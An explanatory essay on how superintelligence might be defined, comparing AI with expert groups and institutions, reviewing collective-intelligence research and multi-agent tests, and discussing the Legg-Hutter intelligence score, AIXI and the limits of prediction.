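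The argument depends on the team being well run, and real teams often aren't. People may overrule the system when it is right, or take so long to check its work that they miss the deadline. A mediocre system could then appear to make people obsolete because the team used it badly. To prevent this, the test has to use the best available way of combining people and the system, so the team being tested is again an idealised group.

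In chess, computers overtook the best individual players years before human partners stopped being useful. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs were by then stronger than nearly all human players, but people who knew how to use them could still improve on their play. The programs have since become so strong that a human partner generally adds little or nothing.

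Chess also shows a weakness in the test. The strongest programs now draw most of their games against each other, so a human partner who finds a slightly better move may still only draw. A difference of zero can therefore mean either that people have nothing to contribute or that the score doesn't reflect what they contribute. The test works properly only on tasks where a better performance would get a better score.

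Genewein and colleagues decided against the obsolescence definition because it sets a higher bar than they wanted. They also thought it invites people to overlook that, even if humans could add no thinking of their own to a powerful ASI, humans would still have to use it to produce results that humans find useful and worthwhile. The researchers conclude that people would be far from obsolete.

The second reason points to a problem with the test. Suppose a machine designs a hospital, and the nurses tell it that they want to see every bed from the desk, while the patients tell it that they want some privacy. If this counts as help, people will improve the design however clever the machine is, and no system could meet the definition on tasks of this kind. If it counts as part of setting the task, the machine could meet the definition while still depending on the nurses and patients. Helping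 and setting the task are hard to separate in practice, because clients often find out what they want only when they see the first draft.

Despite these problems, the obsolescence definition is in one respect closer than DeepMind's own to the idea that institutions are no longer the reference point, because it compares the machine with people who have current tools. If a whole research field, using every tool it has, cannot improve the machine's answers, it can no longer correct them. Today's experts may still be able to improve considerably on the answers of a machine that has only outperformed the experts of 2010.

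### From one company to all of humanity

Leaders of AI companies have also compared AI with human groups, usually in a sentence or two. Altman chose the smallest group. Asked in an August 2025 interview what superintelligence means and how anyone would recognize it, he said a system would feel like superintelligence to him if it could do better AI research than "the whole OpenAI research team" and run OpenAI better than he could. In The Singju Post's transcript, he adds that it would also be better than other people at their jobs.

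This standard uses a real team whose results people can see. As a practical sign, Altman also mentions OpenAI deciding that its chips are best used by letting the AI choose which experiments to run. That sign depends on the company's behavior as well as the AI's ability, since managers might hand over the choice too early or refuse to hand it over at all. The standard also rises as AI improves, because OpenAI's researchers use AI themselves and get more done. The part about running the company compares the AI with one person.

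A year earlier, OpenAI had used organisations in general as a standard. According to PYMNTS, the company showed its staff a five-level scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of the top level as "AI that can do the work of an organization". Metz and Ghaffary (2024) wrote in Bloomberg that executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels, and that OpenAI considered them a work in progress.

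OpenAI's definition of an AI that can do the work of an organisation doesn't specify the organisation's size. An AI that could replace a ten-person accounting firm would be useful but far below DeepMind's threshold, while one that could do everything a large drug company does might be close to it. The definition also requires the AI only to do the organisation's work, not to do it better. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects that the higher levels of OpenAI's scale are explicitly about superintelligence, although OpenAI presented the scale as measuring progress towards human-level AI. The objection is right for large organisations, since no single human can do the work of one.

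In 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had named a larger group. They wrote that within a decade AI might surpass experts in most fields and be as productive as one of the world's biggest companies. This was a forecast, and they did not present it as the definition of superintelligence. The comparison is mainly about the quantity of work. A million copies of a competent but unoriginal system could answer as many letters and write as much software as a giant corporation without solving any problem that the corporation could not. DeepMind's group is of a similar size, but its 30,000 experts are all working on the same hard problem, so a machine can't beat them by doing a large amount of easy work.

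Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is larger still. He first described it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, and repeated the definition in January 2026. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person working remotely could do, including giving directions to humans and ordering materials. It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

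This is far more work than DeepMind's figures require. A million copies working at ten times human speed do 10 million expert-years of work in a year, so they would finish the group's 300,000 expert-years in about 11 days. At 100 times human speed, they would need about one day.

DeepMind's definition compares AI with a large group of people, whereas Amodei's describes the AI itself as a large group and compares each member with an individual human genius. His definition does not require the "country" as a whole to outperform a research field or a government. It very probably would outperform most of them, but that is a prediction about how well the copies would work together. Amodei writes that they could collaborate as humans would, and human collaboration is often poor.

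The 2026 essay also imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. This country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about in that situation, as a way to think about danger. The scenario doesn't replace the definition, which still requires only millions of copies.

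The largest possible comparison group is all of humanity. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has spoken of AI that is smarter than "all humans combined", which can mean at least two things. One is that the machine's output exceeds the sum of everyone's. By that measure, computers became superhuman at arithmetic decades ago. The other is that the machine could beat all of humanity working together on one problem. If the problem is hard to divide among many people, this may be only modestly harder than beating 30,000 experts, because most of the other eight billion people know nothing about the subject. It would be enormously harder for work that divides easily, such as translating every book ever written. As with Altman's test, the people would also have their tools, which now include AI.

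OpenAI's most recent definition comes from a paper that accompanied its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy proposals published on 6 April. As The Decoder quotes it, superintelligence means AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". The comparison seems to be with individuals, although "the smartest humans" could also mean all of them together. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) gives the definition without the last clause, as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. This shorter version sets an ordinary individual threshold, which could be much easier to reach.

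How much harder the full version is to meet depends on which AI assists the humans. An older or weaker assistant sets a reasonably clear threshold, though the threshold rises whenever people get a better assistant. If the assistant is the same system as the one being tested, a person could submit its answer unchanged and get the same score. The machine could then outperform the pair only if the human made the answer worse or delayed it. This condition is stricter than human obsolescence, which requires only a tie. The definition therefore makes sense only if the assistant is weaker than the machine being tested, and it would need to specify how much weaker.

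## Whether human institutions are already superintelligent

A collective threshold requires a superintelligent AI to outperform human institutions, but some writers think institutions are already superintelligences. If so, superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, and a machine that outperformed whole research fields and corporations would only be its latest form.

### The case that superintelligence already exists

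E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, defended this view in two lectures in late 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said in November that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. No car company can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers had to choose the most important information about the wider process to share. Workers used this information to improve their own steps, and the factory became better at solving problems even though its workers were no cleverer than before.

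Weyl thinks that groups depend on common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd reacts only when a child laughs and people realise that everyone else sees it too. A society of well-informed people can therefore still fail to act together. In his December lecture, Weyl described a platform from Taiwan that sorts users by opinion and highlights posts on which opposing camps agree. He urged the audience to accept that "we are the superintelligence", the Columbia Data Science Institute reports. The economist Brad DeLong had written much the same a few months earlier, crediting gossip, gift exchange and bureaucracy, among other things, with turning an African ape into a "superorganism" (DeLong, 2025).

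Weyl's examples are more convincing than his criterion, which is that a group has a capability none of its members has alone. Two people who each remember half of a telephone number meet that criterion, but nobody would call them a superintelligence.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more specific argument in a 2017 essay. He called an individual human "pretty much useless on its own" (quoted in Crivello, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). He said a scientist who makes a breakthrough hands much of the work to computers, other researchers, paper notes and mathematical notation, so the scientist's own thinking is only a small part of it. Chollet used this point against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that one person cannot design an intelligence in one lifetime, because billions of people have lived and none has done it (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

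Crivello replies that individuals drive progress. Both claims can be true. Civilisation explains why nobody found general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, in 1615. It doesn't explain why Einstein found it in 1915 rather than another physicist, since others had much the same journals and mathematics. Chollet's argument also applies to machines. An AI that has learned from humanity's writings and can use its software also draws on civilisation, so we can infer little about what it could do from the weakness of an isolated human.

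Bostrom's 2014 book uses a separate term, "collective superintelligence", for a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system is especially good at tasks whose parts can be done at the same time. It improves when it gains members or organises them better.

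The word "current" prevents any existing company or state from qualifying. Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century, although he allows that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by Ice Age standards. Oddly, a single machine with exactly humanity's present abilities would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's basic definition, because it would greatly exceed every individual, yet humanity itself would not be a collective superintelligence. Weyl is wrong under Bostrom's definition, but only because it excludes everything that already exists. A better test of his claim is how far institutions outperform individuals, and at which tasks.

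### The case against

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are superhuman at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing's best airliner, for example, is probably far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design. Other work gains much less from adding people. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its best player, but it would not have played far above that person's level and would have lost to the world champion.

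Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies are therefore usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He offers no data for this, and such data would be hard to collect. His indirect evidence is that very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. These markets could pool what the staff know, but he suspects that the results often embarrass overconfident managers.

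The stock market is a better candidate for superintelligence than any company listed on it. Yudkowsky regards the share prices of large corporations as "efficient", which roughly means that nobody can reliably tell whether they are too high or too low. The market is therefore better than nearly everyone at pricing these shares. But it can't design an aircraft or write a novel, so its ability is narrow, like AlphaFold's.

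The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in a 2015 essay, "Things That Are Not Superintelligences". He argued that no number of chimpanzees could learn to write by forming a team, and no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could beat a chess grandmaster. His examples show that numbers cannot always make up for a lack of ability, but they leave out training, which institutions do well. A chess federation can train thousands of eight-year-olds for fifteen years, after which a few may be grandmasters themselves.

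Alexander does class both modern corporations and future superintelligences as "non-human optimizers" in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, his 2018 Slate Star Codex reply to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers likewise describes corporations as artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents in society, in a paper abstract quoted by Gizmodo's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist*. These descriptions concern what corporations pursue and how they act, and a corporation could pursue profit relentlessly while being mediocre at working out how to get it.

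Another objection is that organisations are less versatile than people. The essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* attributes this objection to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk, and rejects it. The essay counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and argues that the whole has preferences and great power to achieve them. The objection looks weak, because an organisation can hire a poet or a plumber and then do whatever that person can do. But a company that hires the best poet can only match that poet. Bostrom's basic definition requires a large lead in virtually all domains, and hiring gives an institution that kind of lead in only some.

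The dispute also affects Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. If organisations have been superintelligent for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion, perhaps machines won't cause one either. Yudkowsky answers that a corporation consists almost entirely of human minds, which it can't redesign. It can change its rules and its software, but attempts to improve its own thinking tend to produce more bureaucracy. An AI might be able to improve the programs that do its thinking, and the history of corporations is weak evidence about whether it could keep doing so for long.

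### How much a group adds

The advantage of a group over one person varies enormously with the task. The table gives some simplified cases.

| Task | One person | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgement, independent errors | Right 60% of the time | 101 people: majority right about 98% of the time |
| Yes-or-no judgement, identical errors | Right 60% of the time | 101 people: majority right 60% of the time |
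| Finding an idea that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding | 0.1% | 10,000 people: about 99.995% |
| Finding an idea that each person has a 1 in a billion chance of finding | 0.0000001% | 10,000 people: about 0.001% |
| 1,000 one-hour steps of reasoning, each depending on the one before | 1,000 hours | Any number of people: about 1,000 hours |

The voting result follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, about 61 will be right on an average question, and the number will rarely fall below the 51 needed for a majority. The theorem depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. If they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, their majority vote is no more accurate than one voter's answer.

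Real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose that on half of all questions everyone relies on a single newspaper that is right 60% of the time, and on the other half they judge for themselves. The majority is then right about 79% of the time. Voting can also make a group less accurate than its members. If 101 independent voters each have a 40% chance of answering a misleading question correctly, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting is also limited to choosing among answers already proposed.

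Finding a new answer is a search. If each of n people independently has a chance p of finding an idea, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity. That depends on each physicist's chance of discovering it, which nobody knows for an average physicist in 1915. At 1 in 1,000, about ten of the 10,000 should find it, but at 1 in a billion, even odds of a discovery would take nearly 700 million physicists. The structure of DNA was probably easier to find, since several laboratories were racing to find it in 1953 and another would very likely have succeeded soon if James Watson and Francis Crick had not.

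A group also has to recognise the right idea when someone has it. If 10,000 people each submit a theory, an expert who checks one a day would need about 40 working years to check them all. Computers can check a formal proof quickly, so a large search is practical in parts of mathematics. Testing a theory of gravity can take longer, because the test may have to wait for an eclipse.

Groups help least with long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is that "speed does not parallelize". If a share s of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n people, the time they need, as a fraction of the time one person needs, is

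s + (1 − s)/n

If a quarter of the work is sequential, 10,000 people finish only about four times as fast as one. AISafety.info adds that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. Institutions are often slower than their own members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone shoplifting chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but the company did its thinking about theft by designing procedures, which may have taken months or years.

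Extra people can still make a chain more reliable. In the earlier example of a 20-step project with 95% reliability per step, a colleague who checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten raises the chance of success from about 36% to about 90%. This is one reason mathematicians send each other their proofs. Checking takes time, so it improves accuracy but not speed.

Yudkowsky argues that adding people does little to improve play in chess, a game that combines long chains of reasoning with search. As evidence, he cites a 1999 internet game between the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a team that anyone in the world could join. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day for each move and chose it by vote, with advice from several strong young players, including 15-year-old Irina Krush. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months.

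The game also gives some support to the other side. Most of the voters would have lost quickly on their own, but the team gave the champion a long and difficult game, probably harder than any of its regular advisers could have given him alone. Its members could examine different continuations at the same time and warn each other about mistakes. But they also had chess programs and far more time than in a normal game, so the result doesn't show how much of their strength came from their numbers.

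### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. If the same were true of groups, it would make more sense to treat "what a large group can do" as one quantity. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested this with 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

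Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which Woolley and colleagues call c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. The next factor accounted for 18% and 20%. In intelligence tests of individuals, the main factor typically accounts for 30–50%. A group's c score also predicted how well it played draughts, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be perfect prediction).

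Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). c was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

Later research casts doubt on c. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a later task, so c accounts for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in that performance. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce c succeeded, while every independent attempt partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main effects reliably.

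Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. With so few groups, that finding is also uncertain. The strongest support for a single factor, c, comes from an analysis they describe, in which members of the original team covered 22 of their own studies and 1,356 groups. In that analysis, c again accounts for 44% of the variation. But it leaves out studies that used other tests, and most of those reached different conclusions. *High-performing teams* also cites a review which found that a single factor applies only to well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. The review found several factors for planning, creative work and tasks that involve conflict.

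A research field does mostly the second kind of work. Its members have to decide which problems matter, share out equipment and settle disputes about methods. Experiments in which a few strangers solve puzzles for an afternoon are weak evidence of how 30,000 specialists would do this over ten years.

Even a perfectly reliable c would not show how far groups outperform individuals, because c compares groups with other groups. If five teams of fifty people finished in the same order at every task, one factor would completely explain their ranking. Yet each team might translate documents fifty times as fast as its best member and play chess no better than its best member.

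### Two million AI agents

A definition based on groups of experts can apply to groups of AI systems as well, since a superintelligence might consist of millions of copies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social media platform where more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. They count a group as collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member working alone:

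g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what agent i produces alone, g is what the group produces together, and I is how its members interact. The interaction matters because agents that never read each other's posts are just n separate agents.

Li and colleagues posted 2,158 very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. About 98% received no comments, and only four (0.19%) received a comment with the correct answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that commonly run the agents, scored 7.0% and 15.7% alone. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussion as a whole reached the right answer three times, while the two models alone got five and seven right. The gap is only a few questions, so it is weak evidence that discussion made the agents worse.

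Results were similar on much easier tasks. Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems, with the necessary facts scattered over several comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems and made 12 attempts at the other 10, of which 11 were correct. Of 50 threads where agents only had to continue a count, 35 received no replies. The other 15 received 17 replies, and only 6 of those gave the right next number.

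These results show that a large number of agents is not enough. They are much weaker evidence of what the same agents could do with assigned roles and a reason to answer. A human laboratory would also fail the test if nobody on its staff had the job of reading the question. A definition therefore has to measure how the members interact as part of their performance. The number of copies and their individual scores cannot by themselves show that a million copies have passed a collective threshold.

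### One ability or many

The evidence suggests that how much large groups outperform individuals depends on the task. They do far better at designing an airliner and at searching for ideas that many people have a modest chance of finding. At chess, they may do a little better than their best member. In a long calculation that nobody can split up, they are more accurate but hardly any faster. Weyl's claim is reasonable for the first two tasks and wrong for the last, so calling institutions superintelligent without saying at what is misleading.

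How far the collective threshold lies above the individual one depends on how much extra people help with the task. When they add little, a machine that clearly outperforms the best individual has already outperformed most of what a group could do. But such a machine may still be far behind a group on work that divides well, such as aircraft design. DeepMind's idealised collective reflects this by using either the best individual or the best size of group.

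Machines could therefore pass the collective threshold for some kinds of work long before others. They are likely to pass it early for long, fast reasoning, because no institution can hire someone who thinks a hundred times as fast as other people. They could pass it later for pooled judgement, even with millions of copies of a system. If the copies share the same mistakes, voting won't correct them, and a panel of less able people with different training could still do better.

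## Measuring intelligence without a human comparison

A definition that compares a machine with people has to specify which people, what tools they have and how long they can take. An absolute scale would avoid these choices by measuring each machine without reference to anyone else. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a scale for machines. They did not want to base it on IQ, which only shows how a person performs relative to a larger group, because some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the average machine would keep improving as technology advanced.

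### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

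The Legg-Hutter score adds up the agent's expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, which lies between 0 and 1.
- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, including its rules for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
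- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a random string of that length needs a program about as long as the string. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

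The score is higher for systems that do well in many environments. Deep Blue would score very low because it only plays chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic learning program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

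The formula does not depend on what is inside the agent, so π could also stand for a whole research field, with its members' joint decisions as its actions. This would give an exact collective threshold, which a machine passes if its Υ is higher than the field's, although nobody can calculate either number.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical ideal, devised by Hutter, that achieves the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It works in four steps:

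1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. The starting probability of each hypothesis halves with every extra bit of complexity.
2. After each observation, it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the rest.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the expected future reward under each hypothesis and averages the results by probability.
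4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then returns to step 2.

Suppose AIXI is playing the coin game and has only two hypotheses. One is that the coins are fair, with a complexity of 1 bit, and the other is that both coins have two heads, with a complexity of 4 bits (both figures are invented). The starting odds are therefore 8 to 1 for fair coins. Guessing one head has about a 44% chance of winning and guessing two heads about 33%, so AIXI guesses one. If two heads come up, the odds fall to 2 to 1, because fair coins land this way only a quarter of the time. Guessing two heads now has a 50% chance of winning and guessing one head about 33%, so AIXI switches.

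A guess in this game doesn't affect later tosses. When actions do affect the future, AIXI may give up a small reward now for a larger one later. It also needs no separate rule for exploring, because an experiment that could lead to larger rewards already has a high expected value.

AIXI has the highest average reward, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player would be saying yes every time, but in that round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

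### How the reference machine affects the ranking

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, just as a program's length depends on the programming language. The table shows an invented example with only three environments.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in environment 3 | Score if K = 1, 2, 3 | Score if K = 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
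| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.650 |

With complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A then scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and narrowly beats agent B. A different reference machine could reverse the complexities, and B would then win easily, although neither agent has changed.

Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching computers adds at most the length of the interpreter to an environment's complexity. But each bit changes the environment's weight by a factor of two, so an interpreter only 100 bits long could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

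*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the effect can be extreme. For any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen behaviour but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program and gets most of the weight. An AIXI built on that machine would keep to the chosen behaviour because it would expect to lose all future reward by departing from it, and it could score close to the minimum when measured with another reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

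They also say that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to allow only machines that a short program can imitate on a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Genewein and colleagues write that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, because the interpreter has a fixed size, but that it may matter in practice.

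The proof therefore rules out a score that holds for every reference machine, but it doesn't show that two sensible reference machines would rank a research field and Deep Blue differently. They might well give different rankings when the two systems are close, such as a research field and an AI that is only slightly better.

### Turning the score into a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, no one could compute the score. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell which of those will finish running. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and the definition is useful even though nobody can check for every possible regularity.

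Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. But for brute-force versions, computation must grow very rapidly to produce steady gains in intelligence.

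Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tested AI systems with a related measure that can be estimated, Levin complexity. It adds a cost for running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

In the test, an AI must continue a sequence such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, which lists the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A small language model serves as the reference machine. The difficulty of a sequence depends on the shortest hint found, measured in bits, that lets this model continue it correctly, such as "chemical elements". A hint takes more bits if the model assigns it a lower probability. The test-maker starts with the rule and generates the sequence from it, so a weak system can set questions that much stronger systems fail.

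Twelve language models attempted 51 sequences and did worse on those with higher estimated difficulty (a rank correlation of −0.79). The fitted success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below one in three at about 190 bits of estimated difficulty. The hardest sequence was rated at 380 bits, which leaves room to measure stronger systems, although few sequences were in that range.

The choice of reference machine also affected these results. With a different small model as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the one-in-three point at 178 bits. With a third, the estimate was 283 bits, well beyond the hardest question that the third model could verify. Hernández-Orallo also acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. No people took the test, but human culture still shaped the scale because the reference machines learned from human writing. The test also covers only sequences,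 so its results are weak evidence of who would run a laboratory better.

### Whether all computable worlds matter

An agent could score well on average over all computable worlds without being especially useful in ours. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the Legg-Hutter score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about thirteen characters of plain text. On any ordinary reference machine, a realistic description of a hospital would be far longer, so how well an agent ran one would have almost no direct effect on its score.

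Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the weighting itself. They call "simplicity" a vague word and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Their main concern is missing data. Suppose 2% of voters answer a poll and 60% of those support a candidate. Support among all voters could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%, and polling more people with the same response rate would not narrow the range. The answers provide no evidence for the simplest assumption, which is that the other 98% have similar opinions.

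Genewein and colleagues defend the weighting as mathematically motivated. It makes AIXI's method of prediction the most data-efficient on average over all computable environments. This is only a partial answer, because that average uses the same weights that Dominitz and Manski dispute. But without any weights, it is often impossible to say which of two agents is more intelligent overall. Dominitz and Manski accept that when the true environment is unknown, there is usually no single best way to choose between reasonable actions.

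To make the score more relevant, Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting it to tasks "of current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. A softer approach would give such tasks more weight, for instance by choosing a different reference machine. The score's dependence on the reference machine would then be useful, but someone would have to decide what interests people. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" has the same problem.

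AIXI also cannot represent an environment that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. This is a serious gap in a theory of ideal intelligence, since markets and negotiations depend on what other capable agents will do. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for other such agents.

### Why DeepMind's threshold still refers to people

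Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally. They use it for the idea of a continuum with AIXI at the top, and to work out what happens as a test covers more kinds of task. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but if both have learned from the same data, AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set broadens.

However, nobody knows how a median person or a research field would score on this scale, so readers who were told that ASI begins at 0.7 would not learn what such a machine could do. DeepMind's actual threshold, outperforming large groups of experts, is less exact but much more informative.

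Prior knowledge makes it even harder to place people on the scale. AIXI is a learning method that starts without data, so Genewein and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with a training method, not a trained AI. To compare AIXI with a trained model, testers would first have to give AIXI the same training data. The same presumably applies to comparing AIXI with a research field, whose strength lies largely in what its members have already learned.

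### Defining superintelligence by internal dynamics

*Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (Chae, 2026) also avoids a human comparison, by defining superintelligence by how a system's internal activity changes over time. After a small disturbance, some patterns of activity settle quickly and others slowly. Chae counts a system as superintelligent if a substantial share of these patterns still settle slowly however large the system grows, while its overall level of activity stays stable. The slow patterns are supposed to keep its thinking flexible, and the stability to keep it coherent.

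Chae's evidence comes from simulating the equations with up to 960 variables. More than 99% of the patterns were slow even at moderate sizes, and almost none were when Chae removed the term that keeps activity circulating. Taken literally, the criterion would count the simulated system as superintelligent even though it had no tasks to perform. Chae also argues that Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do not generally reach this state. A Transformer could therefore outperform every research field without meeting the criterion.

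Legg and Hutter take the opposite view and do not care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside". They would accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers if it performed well in enough environments. To find out whether Chae's criterion is related to ability, researchers would have to give the same tasks to systems that meet it and systems that don't, so they would still need a measure of performance.

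## Why superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

Genewein and colleagues write that an artificial superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Even AIXI, the ideal agent, can lose to an opponent who breaks a pattern that AIXI has good reason to trust. A real machine that outperformed whole research fields would have further limits because it would run on ordinary computers.

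Knowledge and power need to be considered separately because either can exist without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead but can't prevent it, and a demolition crew can bring down a chimney without knowing where any single brick will land.

### What nobody can predict

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the exact state of everything in the universe at one moment. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such a mind, including the future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a superintelligence whose thinking power was limited only by the laws of physics would be unable to predict some important things.

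One argument that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially, so a forecast is reliable only for a limited time. Real instruments have finite precision, so a superintelligence could not avoid this limit by knowing the present exactly, as Laplace's imagined intelligence does. After about ten days, for example, a weather forecast is less accurate than a guess based on past records for the same place.

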